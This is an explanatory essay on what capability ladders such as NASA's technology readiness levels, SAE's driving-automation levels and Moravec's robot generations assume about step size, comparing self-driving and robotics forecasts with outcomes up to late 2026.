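# What capability ladders and tier frameworks assume about the size of each step

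## What a ladder of levels states and what it leaves out

Technology readiness levels are a nine-point scale for how developed a new technology is, from a physical principle in a research paper to a machine that has worked in space. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The agency moved to nine levels in the 1990s, and industry and the US Air Force adopted the scale with small changes. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, defined each level and roughly estimated the cost of reaching it.

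| Level | What someone has shown | Cost of reaching it, according to Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold | Very low |
| 2 | The principles have a possible application | Very low |
| 3 | The concept works in analysis and in a first experiment | Low |
| 4 | The components work together in a laboratory | Probably several times level 3 |
| 5 | The components work in realistic surroundings | Probably several times level 4 |
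| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A fraction of level 7 on the ground, nearly the same in space |
| 7 | A near-full-scale prototype works in space | A significant fraction of level 8 |
| 8 | The finished system passes its flight tests | Typically the highest of all |
| 9 | The system has flown successful missions | Less than level 8 |

A ladder is an ordered list of levels meant to describe progress in a capability. A level is one named stage, and a step is the gap between two adjacent levels. Ladders have become a common way to describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI) too. Engineers grade cars by six levels of driving automation, and the AI company Anthropic ties its safeguards against misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model to numbered safety levels. Each list fixes an order, but people who plan by it also want to know how hard the next step is and how long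 it will take. Mankins's numbers 1 to 9 don't show this, and what little he offered on the subject is in the cost column.

### Describing, forecasting and triggering a rule

Describing a system requires less of a ladder than any other use. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's systems engineering handbook, treats a readiness level as a record of what a team has demonstrated and under what conditions. The handbook prescribes a separate assessment of how difficult it will be to move from one level to the next. Mankins (1998) had already seen the need for one in *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)*, which proposed five classes of difficulty to go with the readiness levels and gave a probability of success for each. He put a normal research effort's chance of success at 99% in the easiest class and 10 to 20% in the hardest, where the project needs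 a fundamental breakthrough.

Forecasters have often skipped that second assessment and worked directly from the level numbers. In *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, El-Khoury and Kenley (2014) reviewed such models and sorted them by their assumptions, many of them unstated. Their basic complaint is that a technology at level 6 can still need long and costly development, while another at level 2 can be easy to develop. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has also used levels to forecast the effects of AI. It compared the levels of current AI systems with the requirements of occupations to assess how work may change over the next five to ten years.

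Order alone supports the weak forecast that less can still go wrong for a technology at level 7 than for one at level 3, because it has fewer steps left. El-Khoury and Kenley checked this on a NASA dataset of 19 aeronautical technologies. The standard deviation of the time remaining to level 9 stayed above ten years up to level 5 and dropped to 5.6 years at level 6. One technology, the tiltrotor (an aircraft whose rotors swivel between lift and forward flight), accounts for most of that drop, so the result is better evidence that the spread shrinks than of how much it shrinks.

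A level at which a rule or commitment takes effect is also a threshold. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016) barred a large weapons programme from "Milestone B" approval, the gate to full engineering development, until an official certified that its technology had worked in a "relevant environment", NASA's phrase for level 6. The current Code makes that demonstration only one of several factors in the decision. NASA also looks for level 6 in its own projects. *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that nine of 11 projects had matured their critical technologies to that level by the preliminary design review.

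In procurement, reaching a level lets a project move to the next stage, and a step that takes longer than planned adds expense and delay. Reaching one of Anthropic's safety levels instead brings new obligations, and the danger is that a step turns out shorter than expected, because the safeguards may not be ready.

### What kind of number a level is

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the standard account of why arithmetic on level numbers can fail. He classified scales by the ways they can be renumbered without becoming less useful.

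On a nominal scale, the numerals are only names, like the numbers on football shirts, and you can swap any two. An ordinal scale gives only order, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, so any renumbering that keeps the order is equally valid. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or calendar dates, equal differences mean equal amounts. You can change the size of the unit or move the zero point, and because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

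Readiness levels are ordinal. El-Khoury and Kenley remark that the letters A, B, C and D would serve just as well. Numerals tempt people to subtract one level from another more than letters would, but the fact that 6 − 5 equals 8 − 7 gives no reason to think that the step from level 5 to level 6 matches the step from level 7 to level 8 in difficulty, cost or time.

Averages fail for the same reason. Suppose one satellite design has a component at level 3 and another at level 9, while a rival design has both components at level 5. The first design averages 6 and the rival 5, so the first looks more mature. But the scale is ordinal, so the nine levels could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 8.2, 8.4, 8.6 and 9. The first design would then still average 6 but the rival would average 8, putting the rival ahead even though neither design has changed. NASA's rule avoids this problem because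 it gives a system the lowest level found among its parts, which puts the rival ahead under either numbering.

Engineers have done arithmetic on readiness levels in real programmes, even though the levels don't support it. In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) examined an index that multiplies the levels in matrices, and objected that several major defence programmes had adopted it without adequately scrutinising its mathematics.

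Stevens himself saw little point in outlawing averages on ordinal scales. He granted that they often lead to fruitful results, and wrote that they err to the extent that the intervals are unequal. Some statisticians reject his typology as a guide to method. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that its users neglect both the classical criticisms and several decades of work in data analysis. Whether a given calculation is harmless therefore depends on how unequal the steps are, an empirical question that the label "ordinal" does not settle.

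### Five assumptions that readers add

Someone who plans by a ladder usually takes more from it than an order. The additions are these:

1. Systems reach the levels in order.
2. Progress runs along one dimension.
3. The steps are of similar difficulty.
4. The steps take similar time.
5. Observers can tell when a system has reached a level.

Readiness levels are a good test of these assumptions because engineers have used them for decades and have some data. Technologies don't even always go through the levels in order. Mankins noted that not every technology goes through the demonstrations at levels 6 and 7. *It's All Rocket Science* (Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley, 2012) covers techniques for stabilising surplus nuclear material from weapons production. The US Department of Energy put these into operation as one-of-a-kind prototypes after a safety review, so they went into use without reaching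 level 8 or 9, and level 4 barely existed for them as a separate stage. Technologies can also move down. Under NASA's rules, a flight-proven system that goes into a new design or environment drops from level 9 to level 5, at least until engineers have reassessed it.

It is less clear that one dimension is enough for AI. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* uses nine separate five-level scales, for language, vision, creativity and so on, and they place the same difficulty at different levels. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or present false information as if it were true. The scale for knowledge and memory places solving this problem at level 5, and the language scale places critical thinking at the same level. The scale for metacognition, meaning a system's monitoring of its own thinking, places critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes the mismatch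 to the experts' different views of how hard the problem is and says that future versions may need to harmonise the scales.

How difficult each step appears depends on what one measures. In *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015) used development costs from NASA missions as a proxy for the size of each step. They found an S-shaped curve with the largest steps between levels 6 and 8, and they warn that relative sizes vary from one technology to another. El-Khoury and Kenley describe an earlier calibration by Edmund Conrow, who had experts compare the maturity of levels in pairs and fitted a curve to their answers. In Conrow's formula, a level's adjusted value grows with the cube of its number, which makes the last step 31 times the size of the first. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that the experts' judgements mean much,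 since it is unclear what "2.5 times more mature" would mean. On the podcast Lab to Market Leadership, Mankins called the move from level 1 to level 2 the hardest. These answers need not conflict, since having an idea can be the hardest step and also nearly the cheapest.

Calendar time varies most visibly. El-Khoury and Kenley's NASA dataset includes the tiltrotor and the supercritical wing, a wing shape for flight near the speed of sound:

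| Years for each step | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiltrotor | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Supercritical wing | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

The figures come from interviews held long afterwards, and a step recorded as zero years must have taken some time. Still, each technology had one very slow step, and that step was different for each technology. The tiltrotor took 47 years to go through all the levels. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven.

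A technology's speed through the early steps was a poor guide to its speed through the later ones. Across the 19 technologies, those that moved quickly through one of the first four steps tended to move quickly through the other three. The correlation between the times for steps 2→3 and 3→4 was 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale), but between steps 1→2 and 6→7 it was −0.07, which is close to zero. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the relationship may disappear because a technology passes after level 6 from a research laboratory to the people who must build a working product. The data for the late steps cover only about a dozen technologies, so the lack of correlation there is tentative.

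According to NASA's handbook, the definitions of levels seem straightforward but are difficult to apply. Engineers from different fields mean different things by a "breadboard" (a rough working assembly of components), and a team must judge whether its device is close enough to a prototype to count as one. The OECD requires a system to consistently and reliably possess most aspects of the capability at a given level. Under that rule, its experts placed the language models of November 2024 at level 3 for language, although those models hallucinated and lacked well-formed analytical reasoning. A rule requiring every aspect would have left them at level 2.

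### Step size and pace

A simple model separates difficulty from time. Suppose the levels sit at points c1, c2, c3 and so on along some underlying scale. The size of a step is the distance between two neighbouring points, and the time it takes is that distance divided by the pace of progress. A ladder gives only the order of the points (c1 < c2 < c3), so the distances and the pace have to come from another source.

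The underlying scale might be money, hours of research or a score on a test. For AI models, one candidate is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computing power, a training run that uses it has twice the effective compute of an equally large run with the old algorithm.

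If four levels are separated by steps of size 1, 1 and 6, a constant pace of 1 a year covers the steps in 1, 1 and 6 years. If the pace instead starts at 1 and grows continuously, doubling every year, it is 2^t after t years, and the distance covered is (2^t − 1) / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Progress therefore reaches a point at distance c from the start after t = log₂(1 + 0.693c) years. The upper three levels are at distances 1, 2 and 8, so progress reaches them after 0.760, 1.255 and 2.710 years. The time each step takes is the difference between the times at which progress reaches its two levels, starting from 0 at the lowest level.

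| Step | Size | Years at constant pace | Years if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Third | 6 | 6 | 1.46 |

Under the doubling pace, two steps of equal size take different times, and a step six times as large as the one before it takes only about three times as long. The model assumes that reaching a level doesn't change the pace. This is a simplification for AI in particular, because a system that helps with AI research can make the next level arrive sooner.

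The dates when a technology reached each level don't show how large the steps were unless we also know its pace. Suppose it has climbed one level a year for three years. The steps may have been equal and the pace constant, or each step may have been twice the size of the last while the pace grew continuously, doubling every year. These two histories support different forecasts. If the steps keep doubling in size but the pace stops growing at the end of the third year, the fourth step takes 1.44 years and the fifth 2.89. With equal steps and a constant pace, each still takes one year.

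## The six levels of driving automation, the forecasts built on them and the outcome

Engineers, regulators and carmakers describe self-driving technology with six numbered levels, from a car with no automation to one that can drive itself anywhere. Between about 2015 and 2020, companies predicted dates for reaching those levels. Most of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can be compared with the outcome.

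The levels come from SAE International, an association of engineers, which publishes them as standard J3016. SAE International, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines each level by who does which part of the driving:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over in trouble | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
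| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3: conditional | System | System | The user, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

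The last column is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as types of road, weather, light, speed and an area on a map. A level 5 system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, and it still counts as level 5 if the law, rather than the technology, stops it at a border.

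With a level 2 feature, the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when alerted. At level 4, nobody has to be available to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop if something fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. The level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car could have level 1 cruise control, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature for parking.

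### What the numbering implies

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own levels, 0 to 4, in May 2013. Its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* presented them as a "continuum" and called the crash-avoidance technologies of the day "the building blocks for what may one day lead to a driverless vehicle". NHTSA knew of no prototype that could use public roads without a driver ready to take control. The top level therefore described products that did not exist, and the "building blocks" phrase was a guess about how engineers would build them.

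SAE took most of its scheme from a German research institute, added level 5 and published the first edition in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) gave detailed definitions of only the top three levels. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) used "operational design domain" in place of the vaguer "driving mode".

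SAE has been inconsistent from the start about whether its levels form a sequence. A leaflet for the first edition, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, notes that the levels "imply no particular order of market introduction", but its other side advertises "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels". The 2016 edition kept the phrase about progression, and its chapter of clarifications had no clause on order. SAE added one two years later, and SAE International's *J3016* (2018) states in a heading that level assignments are "nominal, rather than ordinal, and are never fractional". In the 2021 edition, SAE International explains that the numbers imply no hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, but the last page still includes the words "step-wise progression".

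At each step from level 1 to level 4, the machine takes over another part of the driving, and level 5 removes the limits on where it works. "Nominal" is therefore too strong a word for the levels if it means, as it did for Stevens, that you could swap any two numbers without loss. But the order only describes how the driving is divided between person and machine. It may not match the order in which companies can build the systems, and it doesn't measure how hard each one is to build.

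SAE gives an example of a higher level that is easier to reach than a lower one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep everything else out of their way. A level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather faces what SAE calls a significantly higher technological bar. The division of labour between driver and system is a separate dimension from the operating conditions, and SAE acknowledges that its taxonomy "collapses these two axes" into one set of levels for simplicity. The step in difficulty from level 3 to level 4 can therefore be large, small or even negative, depending on the operating conditions.

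According to SAE, manufacturers assign levels by design intent, and no set of tests could determine a car's level. A prototype that its maker intends as level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver supervises from behind the wheel. A company that promised level 4 by 2021 could therefore claim success with a supervised test fleet. A better test of a forecast is whether the public could buy the car, or ride in it with nobody at the wheel.

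### The forecasts and what happened

Carmakers readily treated the levels as stages to pass through in order. When BMW announced a partnership with the chipmaker Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye in July 2016, it described level 3 as "eyes off", level 4 as "mind off" and level 5 as the final stage, "driver off". Brad Templeton, who had worked on Google's self-driving car, explained why this view appealed to carmakers in *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018). He observed that their expertise lay in driver assistance, which gave them a lead if the levels were a progression. Marketing departments also invented levels in between, such as "Level 2-plus", which SAE rejects.

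The table sets some prominent forecasts beside the outcomes.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | McKinsey, a consultancy: up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous | Not yet due |
| July 2016 | BMW, Intel and Mobileye: highly and fully automated driving in series production by 2021 | BMW's first level 3 feature reached German buyers in 2024 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a level 4 car without steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022; Ford never launched the car |
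| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| May 2017 | RethinkX, a think tank: self-driving fleets will provide 95% of US passenger miles by 2030 | Not yet due |
| July 2017 | Audi: a level 3 feature for traffic jams in the new A8 | Audi never activated it for customers and gave it up in 2020 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
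| March 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's car project: up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Public driverless rides in Phoenix from October 2020; about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025; about 1,300 vehicles in December 2026 |
| July 2020 | Musk: the basic functionality for level 5 will be complete in 2020 | Tesla's system for private owners still needs supervision in December 2026 |

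Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was too optimistic. The table can't show how well the industry predicted overall, because people are more likely to remember bold predictions that failed than cautious ones. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industry was close to level 5. He thought that companies promising autonomous cars by the early 2020s probably meant level 4, within restricted areas. His forecast was much better than most of those in the table because he paid attention to the operating domain.

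General Motors' driverless taxis and BMW's level 3 feature each arrived about three years late. Musk's claim about level 5 is almost six years overdue, and still no company offers a car that drives itself wherever a person could. Waymo's 3.9 million driverless miles a week come to about 200 million a year, which is about 0.006% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive, and the RethinkX forecast has four years left.

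### What was on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. In September 2026 it opened to riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that month, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

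Tesla started later and is growing fast from a small base. It began in Austin in June 2025 with at most a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor. More than a year later, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still described progress as slow. Tesla's total unsupervised miles then rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to over a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

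By October, Musk was calling the race with Waymo no contest, based on one week in which Tesla drove more miles in Austin than Waymo had averaged a week there in the spring. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, compared the whole networks. Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.90 million a week in the second quarter, seven times as many. Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving.

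Level 3 private cars have done less well. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. Nevada and California also approved the system. In January 2026, after weak demand and high costs, Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class, the model in which it first appeared. China approved its first two level 3 cars in December 2025. One may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

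Growth within a level can be as dramatic as a move between levels. Kothari recounts that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. At the spring 2026 rate, it drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. The later miles are also harder, since the early ones were mostly tests with a person at the wheel. None of this growth changed the level, and neither did a setback in 2026, when Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months. The cars could do less during the pause, but they were at level 4 before, during and after it.

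### Why driverless taxis overtook level 3 private cars

Companies did not move through the levels in order. If they had, level 3 private cars would have become common before level 4 taxis. Templeton pointed out in 2018 that products had not appeared in sequence. By his account, the first automated vehicle on the market was the Navia, a slow shuttle with no driver controls, which would count as level 4. Tesla's Autopilot, which he calls the first commercial level 2 system, came later and used entirely different technology. Driverless prototypes had finished the US military's desert race by 2005.

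Since then, the order in which levels 3 and 4 arrived has depended on the country. In the United States, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, and Mercedes won its first state approval for level 3 in 2023. In China, the technology company Baidu received permits for paid taxis with only passengers inside in August 2022, more than three years before the first level 3 approvals for private cars. In Germany, Mercedes put its level 3 system, Drive Pilot, on sale before any driverless taxi service opened. Japan had a level 3 car even earlier, in March 2021, when Honda offered 100 of them for lease. Level 3 use has nonetheless stayed very small, while level 4 taxis have spread.

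One reason is the handover from machine to human. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals. Google tested a highway system on its own employees in the early 2010s. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras in the cars had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at speed. The better the system worked, the less attention they paid, and people who have lost track of the road are slow to take control. Google gave up on the idea. In 2013, NHTSA had listed how best to hand over control as an open research question.

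Pratt noted in his 2017 speech that a car at 65 miles per hour covers almost 100 feet a second. To give a distracted driver 15 seconds' warning, the system therefore has to detect trouble about 1,500 feet (450 metres) ahead, every time. Pratt thought this extremely hard to guarantee, and said that level 3 might turn out to be as difficult as level 4. A level 4 car also has to cope with trouble, but it doesn't have to detect it early enough to warn a driver.

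The other reason is that a taxi company can choose where to operate. It can begin with wide streets in a sunny suburb, map them in detail and add harder areas as the system improves. Templeton recalls that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on the Google project, first wanted the highway car because it was the easiest to build. Templeton and others argued instead for a city taxi in a limited area. A highway car that relies on a human may be easier to demonstrate, but the taxi turned out to be easier to sell as a product that works without one.

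The level 3 features that reached customers fit this explanation. Templeton expected carmakers to concentrate on traffic jams, where the car can hand over control at low speed and stop if nobody responds. Mercedes, BMW and the Chinese ministry settled on roughly that. But a feature that works only in slow traffic on some roads saves a private owner little effort, while a driverless taxi saves its operator a wage on every trip. Money probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the technical difficulty of handover.

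### Two critics and the defence

Templeton has three complaints about the levels. They define a car by what the human does, which he compares to defining the first cars by what the horse no longer did. Numbering them suggests that companies will build them in order. They also imply that self-driving develops from driver assistance, when most of the companies working on driverless cars had started from scratch. He also thinks the levels played a small part in fatal Autopilot crashes, because drivers who took Autopilot for a slightly lower grade of self-driving car paid less attention. He offers no data for this, and drivers could have got the same impression from Tesla's marketing, which he also criticises.

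He proposes moving levels 0 to 2 into a separate document on driver assistance and replacing levels 3 to 5 with a list of operating domains. A rough version would list highways, fast city streets and slow city streets, with about 25 miles per hour separating fast from slow. Level 5 would become the domain "all paved roads". This would have made the forecasts of 2016 easier to check, because companies would have had to name the roads they meant.

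Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated cars, wants nearly the opposite change. He would sort cars by what the person inside has to do in practice. *Safe Autonomy*, by the educational group PAVE, summarises his argument that the levels are not a linear progression, that a higher level is not necessarily safer, and that the scheme reflects an engineer's view rather than a driver's. Both Templeton and Koopman think the level numbers mislead people about progress, but Templeton regards the human's role as the wrong basis for classification, while Koopman thinks SAE hasn't described that role in a way drivers can use.

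SAE's defenders reply that J3016 is a vocabulary. In an interview with SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), one of the people behind the standard called it a convention that "could be other than it is" and said critics couldn't have these arguments without its terms. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told Autonomous Vehicle International that the standard had changed to fit developing technologies and deployment strategies. On this view, the standard is revised to reflect the industry and is not meant to predict it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a glossary on the website of the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, describes a more practical use for the levels, in which a developer who states both a level and an operating domain makes a promise to the public about what the feature can do.

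SAE can fairly say that it did not issue a forecast. It stated in its 2014 leaflet that the levels imply no order of market introduction, before most of the forecasts in the table existed, and the standard contains no dates. NHTSA's "building blocks" come closer to a prediction. But SAE chose consecutive numbers for categories that it later called nominal, and kept a phrase about step-wise progression through four editions. It also did not give its clearest warning a separate heading until 2018, after the carmakers had made their plans. The numbers remain in everyday use. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls them the industry's standard language, and Google DeepMind has borrowed the idea for its levels of AGI.

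### The march of nines

SAE's levels don't measure difficulty, but Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's Autopilot AI team from 2017 to 2022, has proposed a measure he calls the march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Karpathy said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that each further nine takes about the same amount of work.

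If p is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, the number of nines is n = −log₁₀(1 − p). Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

| Reliability per mile | Nines | Average miles between failures | Gain in percentage points | Share of the work to reach 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | – | 20% |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 9 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 60% |
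| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 80% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 | 0.009 | 100% |

In the last column, the first nine is assumed to take as much work as each of the others. A system that works 90% of the time would then look nearly finished with only a fifth of the work done. This would explain why people who had seen good demonstrations made such poor forecasts. Karpathy had a flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, six years before the public could ride in one without a driver. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, going from one nine to five would take seven to ten years.

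Waymo's reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles allow a rough check. They give the number of disengagements, or times when the test driver took over or the system switched itself off.

| Year | Miles per disengagement | Change in nines since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | +0.62 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | +0.04 |
| 2018 | 11,154 | +0.30 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | +0.07 |
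| 2020 | 29,945 | +0.36 |
| 2021 | 7,965 | −0.58 |

From 2015 to 2020 Waymo gained 1.4 nines, or one every 3.6 years, though very unevenly. It then lost more than half a nine in a single year as it expanded its testing in San Francisco, probably because the streets were harder and not because the software got worse. Nines from different operating domains are therefore not comparable. Companies also have some freedom in deciding which disengagements to report. Even perfect data would measure nines per year, whereas Karpathy's claim is about nines per unit of work, and Waymo's staff and budget changed over the period. The figures are compatible with his theory but do not confirm it.

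In newer data, the number of nines depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Hubbard reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 33.3 million miles and had 201 collisions, including the most minor contacts. That is one every 166,000 miles, or slightly more than five nines. The same cars stopped for help from Waymo's remote staff 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles, which is between two and three nines. Collisions per mile had fallen by about 40% since the previous quarter, a gain of nearly a quarter of a nine, but requests for remote help had not fallen. A single quarter proves little, but the two measures clearly don't have to move together, so anyone forecasting in nines has to specify which kind of failure they are counting.

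Each additional nine takes ten times as much driving to verify, even if the work of building it stays constant, as Karpathy suggests. To observe ten failures, a fleet has to drive about a million miles at five nines and 10 million at six. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 million miles driven, which corresponds to almost eight nines. A fleet exactly that safe would need some 800 million miles to record ten deaths, or about four years of driving at Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

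Templeton argues that a self-driving car requires "different ways of thinking", and that even a driver-assistance system made 1,000 times better would not be one. If he is right, a company can't get from level 2 to level 4 just by making the same system more reliable. Tesla has since tried that route, developing its driverless taxis from the assistance software in its private cars. That counts against the strong form of his claim, though he never said the route was impossible. Tesla also replaced most of its hand-written driving code with neural networks along the way, so it did change its way of thinking. It released the first version of Autopilot in October 2015, almost eleven years before its taxis were driving around Austin in any number without a monitor.

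## Dated milestone forecasts: Moravec's robot generations and surveys of AI researchers

Some forecasters choose their own milestones and attach dates to them. In the 1990s, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted when each of four generations of robots would arrive. Since 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do particular tasks. Several of the predicted dates have passed without the predicted machine, but AI systems have already reached some milestones that the surveyed researchers thought were decades away.

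### Four generations, from lizard to human

Moravec set out his scheme in the book *Robot* (1998) and in *Rise of the Robots*, a Scientific American article published the following year. In the article, he forecast "universal robots" as big as people, which owners could program for almost any simple chore. Their minds would develop in roughly the order in which animal intelligence evolved. He measured the computing power they needed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

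| Generation | Animal | MIPS | Multiple of the generation before | Date | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | – | 2010 | Does simple chores, but handles only situations its program covers |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 20 | About 2019 | Learns from success and failure on the job |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 50 | About 2031 | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings |
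| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 20 | 2040 | Abstracts and generalises |

Moravec based his figure for the human brain on the retina. The retina's circuits detect edges or movements in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that efficient software needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as those circuits, so he multiplied by that ratio and rounded up to 100 million MIPS. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina.

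Moravec therefore stated the size of each step, which SAE never did for its levels of driving automation. In the article he dated only the first and last generations, and the two middle dates in the table are based on a steady pace between them. Computing power rises 20,000-fold in 30 years, from 5,000 MIPS in 2010 to 100 million in 2040. It grows by a factor of about 27 every ten years, or doubles every 2.1 years, so a new generation arrives roughly once a decade. This pace was cautious, since by his own account the computing power available at a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s. At that rate, going from the lizard level to the human level would take only 14 years.

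Moravec's forecast also assumed a link between computing power and ability. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. He predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain, which left one to two decades to build a robot that could use that power.

### Fast computers and slow robots

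Computing power arrived earlier than Moravec forecast. In 2010 the fastest desktop processors managed about 150,000 MIPS on a common benchmark, 30 times what his lizard-level robots needed and more than enough for the mouse-level ones. By 2020 the fastest had passed 2 million MIPS. A graphics card released in 2025 for about $2,000 performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which equals Moravec's figure for the human brain if one operation counts as one instruction.

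Moravec's robots came later than he forecast. He correctly expected small robot vacuum cleaners to open up a mass market. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and had sold millions of home robots by 2010. But his robot for 2010 was also supposed to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. The closest match that year was probably the PR2, a two-armed research robot that cost $400,000. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got one to fold towels, but it took more than 20 minutes per towel.

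The second generation, due around 2020, was supposed to improve at its work through practice. Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics put on general sale that year, could climb stairs and inspect industrial sites but did not yet have an arm. By then, OpenAI had trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube by practising in simulation, and such practice is a feature of Moravec's third generation. Laboratories therefore had part of the third generation before anyone could buy a first-generation robot.

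Moravec's first generation of robots probably has not arrived even in 2026. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. But AI systems without bodies can already do the abstract reasoning that Moravec assigned to the fourth generation.

Moravec gave several dates for reptile-like robots. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he thought a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make them possible, which implies a date of about 2001. In 1999 he said 2010, and in an undated talk, *Robots*, he said 2020. A decade was long enough for the growth in hardware, but the robots needed more than hardware.

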